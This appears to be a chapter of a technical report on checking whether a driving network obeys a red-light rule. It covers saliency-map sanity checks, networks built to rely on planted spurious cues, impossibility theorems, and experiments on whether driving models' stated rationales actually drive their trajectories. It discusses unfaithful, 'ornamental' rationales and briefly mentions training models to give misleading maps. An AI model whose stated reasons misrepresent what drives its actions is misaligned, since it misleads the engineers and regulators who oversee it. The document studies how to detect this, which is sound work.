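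*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. First, when the check uses a common measure of similarity between maps, random noise gets an almost perfect score, because two noisy maps have nothing in common. A method can therefore do well because its maps are noisy. Second, randomising the upper layers may leave much of the network's behaviour intact. Many networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also have changed little.

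They also ran an occlusion test on 1,000 photographs, replacing the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the gradient and integrated gradients, which reverses the order from the randomisation test. The researchers, some of whom helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, acknowledge that occlusion is also flawed because it creates unnatural images. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the map depends on the weights, and not to rank the methods that pass.

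A method's result on one network may also not carry over to others. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that conclusions from images did not transfer directly to text. It can also be fairly easy to make a method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a modification that compares the gradients of all the classes and sets irrelevant pixels to zero, which was enough for layer-wise relevance propagation to pass. An engineer should therefore run the randomisation test on the driving network itself and treat a pass as a minimum requirement. The test would catch a method whose maps don't depend on the last three layers, like the one used on PilotNet.

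### Networks built to rely on a false cue

A saliency map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight something the network does not use. To measure this error, researchers need networks for which they already know what the network relies on. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes networks built this way for estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising dog breeds.

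The researchers added one of three false cues to all training images of one class: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag was the name of a hospital and appeared on every image of a child before puberty, so a network could recognise this class from the tag alone.

To test directly whether a network relied on the cue, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer changed to the cue's class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened in more than 85% of cases and "normal" if it happened in fewer than 10% for every cue and class.

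They then tested four attribution methods by comparing pairs of maps with a similarity score. By their rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and anything above 0.75 high similarity. The ideal map in this table highlights the tag and nothing else. The figures are for the hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
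|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network and ideal map, tag present | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network and ideal map, tag present | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal network, tag present | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Spurious and normal network, tag absent | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the methods could find a visible cue when the image contained it. But in the second row, the normal network's maps also resembled the ideal map, although this network did not use the tag. For the dog breeds, its gradient map was closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the spurious network's was (0.71).

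Adebayo and colleagues call this a false alarm, because a user would wrongly conclude that the network relied on the tag. In a rule check, the engineer hopes to find attribution on the traffic light, so the same error would cause a wrong pass. But the scores may exaggerate the problem. The ideal map is blank except for the tag, so any almost entirely dark map will resemble it to some extent. The difference between the first two rows is more informative. It ranges from 0.09 for the gradient to 0.21 for integrated gradients, so the maps did contain some evidence of reliance. An engineer who looked at only one network's map could not measure that difference, which is another reason to train control models.

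The blurred background was much harder to detect. All four attribution methods performed poorly, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Driving images can have similar cues that spread over the whole image, such as dusk, rain or glare from a low sun.

The study also covered two other kinds of explanation. TCAV, the concept method described earlier, detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but not on the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the attribution methods. The other kind, influence functions, estimates which training images most affected the network's result on a test image. For all three cues, including the blur, more of the top-ranked training images contained the cue when the network was spurious. But the user had to start with a test image that contained the cue and notice what the top-ranked images had in common.

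### When the competing cue is unknown

None of the three kinds of explanation reliably revealed a cue that the user didn't already suspect. With TCAV, the scores for legitimate concepts, such as the wrist, did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks. With three of the attribution methods, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar (last row of the table). But a user would normally have only one network's map, and two sound networks can also produce different maps.

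An engineer checking a traffic rule is in a better position, because the rule specifies the cue that should matter. But the engineer may not know what the network uses instead. It might be something obvious, like a queue, or something harder to guess, like the style of kerb at signalled junctions or the camera's exposure at certain times of day.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows why a saliency map may not reveal the cause of an error. The researchers planted a coloured patch in training images, and the network learned to rely on it. When the network misclassified a test image without the patch, the Grad-CAM map of that image could not reveal the cause, because the patch wasn't there. Their alternative method traces the prediction back to pixels in the training images. The same problem arises if a driving network has learned to stop for queues rather than for red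 lights. If it runs a red light at an empty junction, the map of that frame cannot highlight the missing queue. To find the cause, the engineer would need maps of frames in which the network did stop.

Combining maps from many frames makes an unexpected cue easier to notice. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) warns that a network may consistently use a shortcut that its explanations do not reveal in every image. It therefore summarises how much attribution meaningful regions receive across many images. For braking decisions, a table of these summaries might show that "kerb" received more attribution than "traffic light". However, the table would omit any region that the segmentation software does not recognise.

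*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) does not need named regions. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of three models across a dataset. This works best if the shortcut stays in one place, like a tag in the corner of an X-ray. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) criticises an existing method that combines attributions across a dataset for assuming a fixed location, and studies how shortcuts vary between images. In road images, queues and kerbs appear in different places in almost every frame.

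### Missing the right region

A saliency check can also make the opposite error and fail a sound network, because the method may not highlight the evidence the network used. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven saliency methods on chest X-rays with ten common conditions. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven located the conditions less accurately than radiologists did. He also quotes the research team's warning that the maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

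The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for conditions that were small or had complex shapes. Grad-CAM also did better when the network was more confident in its answer. Distant traffic lights are small, and a network may be less confident about them, so an engineer could easily fail a network that responds to them correctly.

The benchmark can't show how often this happens, because it measures agreement with radiologists, not faithfulness. A poor score could also mean that the network used something other than the diseased area. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) cite a network that detected hip fractures partly from the type of scanner. A faithful map of that network would differ from a radiologist's markings, and the difference would be a useful warning.

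### Impossibility theorems

Some errors occur even when the method works as designed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, when the model's output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

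An invented example with a single feature illustrates the problem. Let c be the speed at which a car is closing in on the vehicle ahead. It is currently 5 m/s, and the baseline is 0. The rule is that the car should brake harder as c increases. Four networks plan the following braking, in m/s²:

| Network | c = 0 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 | Attribution to c | Gradient at c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
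| A | 0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| D | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

With only one feature, a complete method must assign it the full difference between the outputs at c = 5 and c = 0, so c gets an attribution of 2.0 in networks A, B and C. But if the car starts closing in slightly faster, A brakes harder, B brakes less, and C doesn't respond. Network D behaves the same as A between 4 and 6 m/s, but c gets an attribution of zero because D brakes at 2.0 m/s² both at c = 5 and at c = 0. A check based on these scores would wrongly pass B and C and wrongly fail D.

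The theorem generalises this. Suppose that a user wants to distinguish two ways in which a network might behave near a given input, such as braking harder or braking less. The user can apply any decision rule to the attribution. Its specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it when it is false, each in the worst case over all the networks considered. Then

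specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no decision rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing. The proof assumes networks flexible enough to bend their outputs as networks B and D do, and ordinary neural networks are. It also assumes that the baseline gives some weight to inputs outside the range of changes the user asks about.

Training might rarely produce such awkward networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For a simple family of curves with random coefficients, they proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used the attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP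 were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

The image experiments have limited relevance to a rule check because they treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten pixels at a time, whereas a check adds up the attribution over a whole traffic light. Changing one pixel slightly barely affects most networks, so the methods had little to detect. But the theorem also covers groups of features, so adding up pixels doesn't avoid the worst case.

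The theorem still allows several options. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change, as the last column of the table illustrates, but it can fail for a change as large as red to green. For that change, using the green-light scene as the baseline, as described earlier, avoids the problem.

The most general option is to change the input and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes. Let L be the greatest rate at which the output can change, δ the size of the change in the input and ε the smallest effect that matters. For one feature, n runs at random points never give a false alarm, and they detect reliance with a probability of at least

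1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the expression in brackets is 0.6, and five runs give a probability of 92%. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels that can all change independently, the researchers put it at about 20,000. Testing a traffic light's colour takes few runs because the light has only a few relevant states, but searching the rest of the image for an unknown competing cue takes many more.

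*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If one network relies mainly on the light and an equally accurate one relies mainly on the queue, faithful rankings of the two cues must differ between the networks. This instability is useful for a rule check, which is meant to tell the two networks apart. But it also means that a good saliency map from one trained network is no evidence about another, even one trained with the same procedure.

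### Disagreement between methods

Guided backpropagation shows how much the verdict on a method depends on the test. It failed the 2018 randomisation tests but later passed them on tasks designed by Yona and Greenfeld. It did better than the gradient in Binder and colleagues' occlusion test. In the false-cue study, it was the best method at highlighting a tag the network used, but its maps also most resembled the ideal map when the network did not use the tag. This may be because it strongly highlights visible structures, which helps whenever such a structure is the right answer.

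Different saliency methods can also give different verdicts on the same network. If one map attributes the braking to the light and another to the car ahead, at least one of them is misleading about what the network relies on. Choosing the map that looks more sensible doesn't test the network. A better test is to repaint the light and remove the car separately, and see which change affects the braking.

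Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of them do similar calculations. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) cite a proof that DeepLift and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation are equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input when a common type of network has no bias terms and the baseline is zero. In that case, matching maps from these three methods would count as only one piece of evidence. Integrated gradients is closely related and can share their errors. Occlusion is a more independent comparison.

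### Confirmation bias

People tend to accept a map that highlights what they expect. In the randomisation tests, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, so it learned nothing general about digits. They thought an analyst could still mistake its integrated-gradients maps for legitimate explanations, because the shape of the digit was visible in them.

The 2022 study tested how people use explanations in practice. Two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, assessed networks that recognised dog breeds. They rated how likely they were to recommend each network on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group about possible false cues and did not tell the other. These are the median ratings:

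| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who didn't know about the cues never clearly rejected a spurious network. The explanations still had some effect, since the spurious network's median rating was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without any. Among participants who knew about the cues, only those with TCAV rejected it. The median rating from SmoothGrad users stayed at 3, even though their maps could highlight a visible cue. TCAV may have been easier to use because it gives a named concept a score, while heatmap users have to judge how much highlighting indicates a problem.

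This result supports fixing the regions and pass marks before anyone looks at the maps. An assessor could also be given unlabelled maps from the trained network, a control model and a network with random weights, and asked which model follows the rule. If the assessor can't tell reliably, the maps should not count as evidence. These precautions address honest mistakes, but a developer can also deliberately train a model to produce misleading maps.

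### Testing the method on networks with known reliance

The false-cue study also suggests that the best safeguard is to measure how often the check is wrong before using it on the network of interest. For the red-light rule, engineers could train two groups of networks in a simulator. In the first group's scenes, queues would form equally often at red and green lights, so only the colour would predict when to stop. In the second group's scenes, the colour would be random and only the queue would predict when to stop. They would confirm what each network relied on by changing the lights' colours and removing cars, then run the saliency check on every network.

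Suppose that each group has 20 networks, and that the check passes 18 of those that rely on the light and 6 of those that rely on the queue. The rate of wrong fails is then 10%, and the rate of wrong passes is 30%. If the engineers initially consider the two kinds of network equally likely, a pass raises the probability that a new network relies on the light to 18/24, or 75%, and a fail lowers it to 2/16, or 12.5%. They could repeat this for small and large lights, or for several saliency methods, and choose the method with the fewest errors. They should then measure that method's error rates again on new networks, because its low error rates in the comparison will be partly due to luck.

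Recent studies test networks that rely on a shortcut to different degrees, which is more realistic than testing only the two extremes. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut in the training images at eleven rates from 0% to 100%. The gap between two accuracy figures showed that the networks relied more on the shortcut and less on real concepts as the rate rose. A good attribution method should then give the real concepts lower scores. The study's own method did so, with a correlation between scores and accuracy gap of 0.85 on photographs of celebrities and 0.82 on everyday scenes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* reports a similar trend for its planted patch. Both studies tested their own methods, and a correlation across networks doesn't provide a threshold for judging a single network.

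The results also apply only as far as the test networks resemble the real one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) had to adapt the randomisation tests from classifiers to detectors, and a planner that outputs a trajectory differs from both. The test networks should therefore have the same architecture and outputs as the real planner, and similar training. Even then, the real network may rely on a cue that the test did not include, and the measured error rates would not cover it.

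## Can a driving model's stated reasons serve as the check?

Many recent VLAs write a short rationale before they output a trajectory. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examines a scene in which Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's open 10-billion-parameter driving model, wrote "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red". A saliency map could at best highlight the lamp, but this sentence also gives the lamp's colour and connects it to the action, so it looks like direct evidence that the model applied the rule.

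Whether a stated reason is evidence depends on how the model uses the text. In the Alpamayo models, a language model processes the camera images and the car's recent motion, then writes the rationale. A second network computes the trajectory from the language model's stored results for the images, motion and text. It could therefore get the traffic light's colour from the images without using the rationale, much as RedLight-VLA's decoder can bypass its slot for the light. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that in some other designs the trajectory does not explicitly depend on the text.

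The training text can also be written after the fact. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) first extracts the car's action from a recorded drive, then uses vision-language models to choose the reason in the scene that best fits that action. The human driver may have acted for a different reason, so a model that imitates these texts well has learned to write plausible explanations, which may not be the true ones.

### Accuracy and agreement

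Yu and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated reconstructions of real drives and labelled 150 pairs of rationales and trajectories by hand. They called a rationale reliable if its claims about the scene were accurate, the manoeuvre was safe, and the reason supported the manoeuvre. Fifty of the 150 failed, 43 of them because of a claim the images did not support, such as a car "directly ahead" that was really in the next lane. Of the rationales about following a vehicle, 40 of 52 were reliable, compared with only 16 of 42 about changing lanes. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these rates may not apply to ordinary driving.

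Of the 100 reliable rationales, 26 came with a trajectory that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning while the car is driving, even if nobody knows whether the text influenced the trajectory.

A match between the text and the trajectory is much weaker evidence, because both may respond to the same image. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested ORION, another driving VLA, and its trajectory depended on the text but apparently not on the text's meaning. The developers' own paper, *ORION* (2025), presents example scenes and claims that the trajectory follows the reasoning. In CARLA, ORION's stated and planned speed changes agreed between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the scenario and the distance. Nguyen and colleagues then inserted a rationale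 that had accompanied braking at every step on an empty road. It shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.437 m on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 m, and repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 m.

ORION's rationales were also often wrong about traffic lights. Within 10 m of a red light, 54% of the rationales that mentioned the light gave the right colour, compared with 87% for Alpamayo 1.5.

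### Five contradictory rationales

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) tested ten driving vision-language-action models and three general-purpose vision-language models on recorded drives from Boston and Singapore. Its 7,285 questions ask which objects affect the car and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with trajectory error. This shows that driving well and answering well are separate skills, but it doesn't show whether any one model's trajectory depends on its rationale.

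A smaller experiment addresses that directly, using one scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light, and four models: Alpamayo 1.5, a driving VLA called OpenREAD, and two general-purpose models. The researchers replaced each model's rationale with five others that call for different behaviour. In one, a pedestrian is approaching the crossing; in another, the light has turned red and the car must brake immediately. The other three call for accelerating, turning left and turning right, respectively. If a model's trajectory followed the text, it would differ clearly across the five rationales.

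They repeated this with the camera images, the vehicle's motion history, or both masked. They graded the differences between the trajectories in words, not metres:

| Inputs available besides the rationale | Alpamayo 1.5 | OpenREAD |
|---|---|---|
| Images and motion history | no effect | no effect |
| Images only | no effect | no effect |
| Motion history only | no effect | some effect |
| Neither | no effect | good effect |

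The general-purpose models also showed no effect while they had the images, and produced degenerate trajectories without them. In a further test, the researchers masked the rationale but kept the images and motion history. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory did not deviate from the human driver's, while OpenREAD's showed some deviation. Chembu and colleagues conclude that vision and motion history dominate and that "reasoning is ornamental". They argue that current driving VLAs produce the language in parallel with the trajectory, so changing one does not change the other.

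That conclusion is broader than the evidence, which comes from two driving VLAs in one scene. The last test also compares each trajectory with the human driver's rather than with the one the model planned using its own rationale, so OpenREAD's deviation may have existed before the text was inserted. The inserted texts also contradicted the images. If the cameras show a green light and the text describes a red one, a sound planner might reasonably follow the cameras.

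This last objection doesn't explain why the text still had no effect on Alpamayo 1.5 when the model had neither images nor motion history. Either its trajectory network cannot use the rationale, or the inserted text did not reach that network properly.

### Editing the meaning of the text

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, by Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), covers many more scenes. It tests Alpamayo 1.5, its predecessor Alpamayo-R1, and AutoVLA on 349 real driving events. It also tests AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from a second dataset, DriveLM.

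The researchers kept the images fixed and edited each model's rationale. Three edits changed its meaning: a language model rewrote the decision (for example, "nudge left" became "nudge right"), a fixed template negated it, or a decision from another scene replaced it. Two others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length.

Any change of wording might shift the trajectory a little, so they also paraphrased each rationale without changing its meaning. The effect of an edit is

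Δ = d(edit) − d(paraphrase)

where d is the average distance between the new trajectory and the one from the original text. If a rewritten decision moves the trajectory by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, Δ is 0.6 m. For scale, they measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. These are the averages in metres:

| Model | Decision rewritten | Negated | Swapped | Text deleted | Filler | Cameras blanked |
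|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | <0.01 | 0.10 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 2.58 |
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 2.37 |
| ORION (DriveLM) | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 2.41 |

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning, 14% to 19% as strongly as it responded to blank cameras. AutoVLA and ORION responded more to missing or meaningless text than to text with the opposite meaning. ORION's result agrees with the shuffled-word experiment.

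These figures measure how far the trajectory moved, but not whether it moved in the direction the text called for. Nguyen and colleagues tested direction on an empty CARLA road by inserting text about a pedestrian or car that wasn't there. Alpamayo 1.5 shortened the distance it planned to travel in two seconds by 0.35 m for the pedestrian and 0.39 m for the car. Text that called for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 m. The effect built up as the vehicle drove, and after 5.9 seconds with the text about the car, it was 20 m behind where it would otherwise have been.

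Nguyen and colleagues also placed obstacles on the road and inserted text saying that the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped when the text was absent. When the text was added, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car in the lane. The model learned from real footage and may use simulated images less well, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of these effects as upper bounds.

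### Removing the object that the text names

In the second half of their study, Manalu and colleagues changed the scene instead of the text. They erased the object given as the reason in a rationale, such as a stopped truck, from every camera frame, along with its shadow and reflections. The model then generated a new rationale and trajectory. They prepared edits for 157 objects from Alpamayo 1.5's rationales, 164 from Alpamayo-R1's and 104 from AutoVLA's.

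The new rationales consistently stopped mentioning the erased object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. The trajectories did not always match the new manoeuvre. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its trajectory stayed about the same. The researchers inspected the results by hand and did not report how often such failures occurred.

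They also compared the direction stated in each unedited rationale with the side on which the trajectory ended. For AutoVLA, the two matched in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 scenes in the other dataset. For Alpamayo 1.5, they matched in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA's trajectories agreed with its text more often, even though the text's meaning hardly affected them.

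The low figure for Alpamayo 1.5 may be partly due to how agreement was measured. A car that nudges right within its lane on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left of where it started. Yu and colleagues found that automatic monitors judged agreement better when given the trajectory's position relative to the lane. In their own hand labels, agreement was 74% for the same model, but that figure covers all kinds of manoeuvre and only reliable rationales.

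### Where the two studies disagree

Both *CausalDriveBench* and the coupling study found that images matter much more than text, and that Alpamayo 1.5 plans almost the same trajectory without its rationale. Their results differ when the text contradicts the scene. Chembu and colleagues found no effect on Alpamayo 1.5, while Manalu and colleagues found an average shift of about half a metre.

The results without the text are compatible with either finding. If the image and the rationale are both reasons to brake, removing the rationale still leaves the image, just as covering the red light in the earlier Shapley example left the stationary car. Deleting the rationale can therefore miss an influence that replacing it with contrary text reveals.

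Differences in scale may explain part of the disagreement over contrary text. A trajectory of several seconds can be tens of metres long, so a shift of half a metre could be hard to see on a plot. An average over 349 events could also combine large shifts in some scenes with none in others, and a single scene might be one with no shift. But the experiments that found an effect had better controls. Both research teams checked the insertion procedure by using it to put each model's own text back, and in Nguyen and colleagues' 24 experiments this changed nothing. *CausalDriveBench* mentions no such check in its description of the masking experiment.

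Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, provide further evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 uses its text. The model turns random noise into a trajectory in ten steps. At each step, they computed the movement v with and without the rationale and combined the two:

v = v_without + w · (v_with − v_without)

With w = 1 this is the ordinary model, and with w = 0 the rationale has no influence. In 300 simulated scenes, the car stayed on the road without causing a collision in 252 with w = 1, and it caused 13 collisions. It succeeded in 243 scenes and caused 21 collisions with w = 0, and succeeded in 254 and caused 10 with w = 0.5. Each figure comes from one run per scene, so some of the differences may be due to chance. A controller that adjusted w at every step did best, with 262 successful scenes and 7 collisions.

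"Ornamental" is therefore a fair description of ORION's rationales, and mostly of AutoVLA's, but probably not of Alpamayo 1.5's.

### Training the rationale and trajectory to agree

Developers can reward a model during reinforcement learning when its trajectory matches its rationale, as NVIDIA did for the Alpamayo family. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in the Alpamayo-R1 version they tested, which lacked this training, than in Alpamayo 1.5, and they attribute the difference to the reward. However, they note that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward. NVIDIA's developers report their own measurements of agreement between rationale and trajectory but, according to Nguyen and colleagues, have not published the method.

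Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tested a stricter reward. Their planner writes a scene description, a justification and a manoeuvre before its trajectory. A separate model, Pinocchio, checks five links, such as whether the description fits the image and whether the trajectory carries out the justification. The planner's reward was essentially

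reward = −(trajectory error) + Σ log c

where c is Pinocchio's estimate of the probability that a link is consistent. A link with c = 0.9 costs the planner about 0.1, and one with c = 0.1 costs it 2.3. These are the results on about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany:

| Training | Average trajectory error | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate trajectories | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
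| Reward for reasoning like the expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

The last column is subject to the circularity problem. Google's Gemini model judged the consistency, and the planner was trained using Pinocchio, which had learned from Gemini's labels, so the training signal closely resembled the evaluation. Gemini's labels agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, so the improvement in consistency is probably real, but it doesn't show whether the planner relies on its stated reasons. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a planner can write a fully consistent rationale and still compute its trajectory without using the text.

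Their test on 66 scenes with artificial hazards, such as a falling cyclist, comes closer because it changes the image. The Pinocchio-trained planner's text and trajectory both responded appropriately and agreed with each other in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (about 4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is two scenes.

Making a driving model's trajectory follow its rationale would also create a risk, because a false rationale can then cause a crash, as the pedestrian trials showed. A third of the Alpamayo 1.5 rationales that Yu and colleagues labelled were unreliable.

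### Testing a rationale about a red light

A rationale has the same weakness as a saliency map. Either can point to the traffic light while the braking depends on the queue, and an engineer can find this out only by changing something and observing the trajectory. With a rationale there are two things to change, the lamp and the sentence. In this invented example, an engineer tries all four combinations at an empty junction:

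| Lamp in the image | Inserted rationale | Planned braking |
|---|---|---|
| Red | "The light is red, so I stop" | 3.0 m/s² |
| Red | "The light is green, so I continue" | 2.4 m/s² |
| Green | "The light is red, so I stop" | 0.8 m/s² |
| Green | "The light is green, so I continue" | 0.2 m/s² |

Changing the lamp changes the braking by 2.2 m/s², and changing the sentence changes it by 0.6 m/s². This model relies on the light's colour, as the rule intends, but the colour mostly affects braking without going through the text. A model can therefore be sound even when its stated reason has little effect on what it does. A model that brakes only for queues would plan no braking in any of the four rows, though its rationale at a busy junction might correctly state that the light is red.

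A rationale can still help an engineer decide what to change. Manalu and colleagues used rationales this way to choose which objects to erase. But a rationale that never mentions the queue gives the engineer no reason to remove it, whereas a saliency map might.

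## What weight can such a check carry in safety approval?

An engineer who has checked a network's explanations still has to convince other people that the car is safe enough for public roads. The usual way is to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the car stops at red lights". Evidence includes test results, analyses and records from the road. Arguments often divide a broad claim into narrower ones.

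Sound evidence can still fail to support a claim. A thousand successful stops at simulated junctions support a claim about real junctions only if the two are similar enough. Reviewers therefore look for defeaters, which are facts that would stop the evidence from supporting the claim.

### A safety case for stopping at red lights

"The perception and planning network stops at red lights" is too vague to defend, because it doesn't say where, how reliably or with which software. A more usable version, invented for this example, is: "At signalled junctions in one named city, software version 4.2 fails to stop for at most one in 100,000 red lights that apply to the car's lane." Four narrower claims could support it:

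| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The network detects the light and its colour early enough to stop | Labelled images, split by distance, weather and time of day | The labels come from the same software that supplied the training labels |
| The car stops in the tested scenes, with and without a queue | Simulation, track tests and supervised road tests | The test reuses the training penalty's definition of a violation |
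| The stop depends on the light's colour, so the results should carry over to untested junctions | Paired scenes with the lamp repainted or the queue removed, and saliency maps | The image editor also changed something else, or control models produce similar maps |
| The operator will notice and correct failures after release | Driving logs, police citations and public reports | Nobody records some of the violations |

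The third claim matters because testing alone would take so long. If the true failure rate were one in 100,000, the probability of handling n red lights without a failure would be (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 300,000 red lights. The engineers would need that many successes in a row, in conditions representative of the city, to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. Strictly, they would have to start again with each new software version.

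The saliency result belongs under the third claim, beside the paired scenes. Suppose that in 2,000 frames of braking at empty junctions, the light nearly always received more attribution than any other marked region, and clearly more than in the control models. This would support the claim that the network uses something at the light's position, but not that the colour matters or that the car stops before the line.

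How much this adds depends on how often the method is wrong. In the earlier example, the check passed 90% of the test networks that relied on the light and 30% of those that relied on the queue. Suppose the paired scenes have already made the engineers 95% confident that the new network relies on the light, which is odds of 19 to 1. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3, or 3, and raises their confidence to 98%. A fail divides the odds by 0.7/0.1, or 7, and lowers it to 73%. So a pass adds little, while a fail is a good reason to delay the release and investigate. If the same unusual scenes could mislead both tests, a pass adds even less.

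Some findings would discredit the saliency evidence without showing that the car is unsafe. A reviewer might learn that the same network with random weights also passes the saliency check, that the developers trained the network with an explanation loss, or that they chose the saliency method after seeing the maps. To prepare for this, the reviewer can remove the saliency result and ask whether the remaining evidence still supports the claim. If it doesn't, the argument relied too heavily on the maps. But if the car drives through a red light at an empty junction, that is direct evidence against the main claim, whatever the maps show.

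### What regulators and standards ask for

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, the rules centre on the safety case, which must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Authorities assess the evidence, including the credibility of simulations, and may require demonstrations, audits or further tests. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, notes that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

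According to UN News (2026), the system must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver and record safety-relevant data. Manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that it complies with traffic rules. None of these requirements calls for an explanation of a network's decisions, although a manufacturer could offer a saliency result as part of its safety case.

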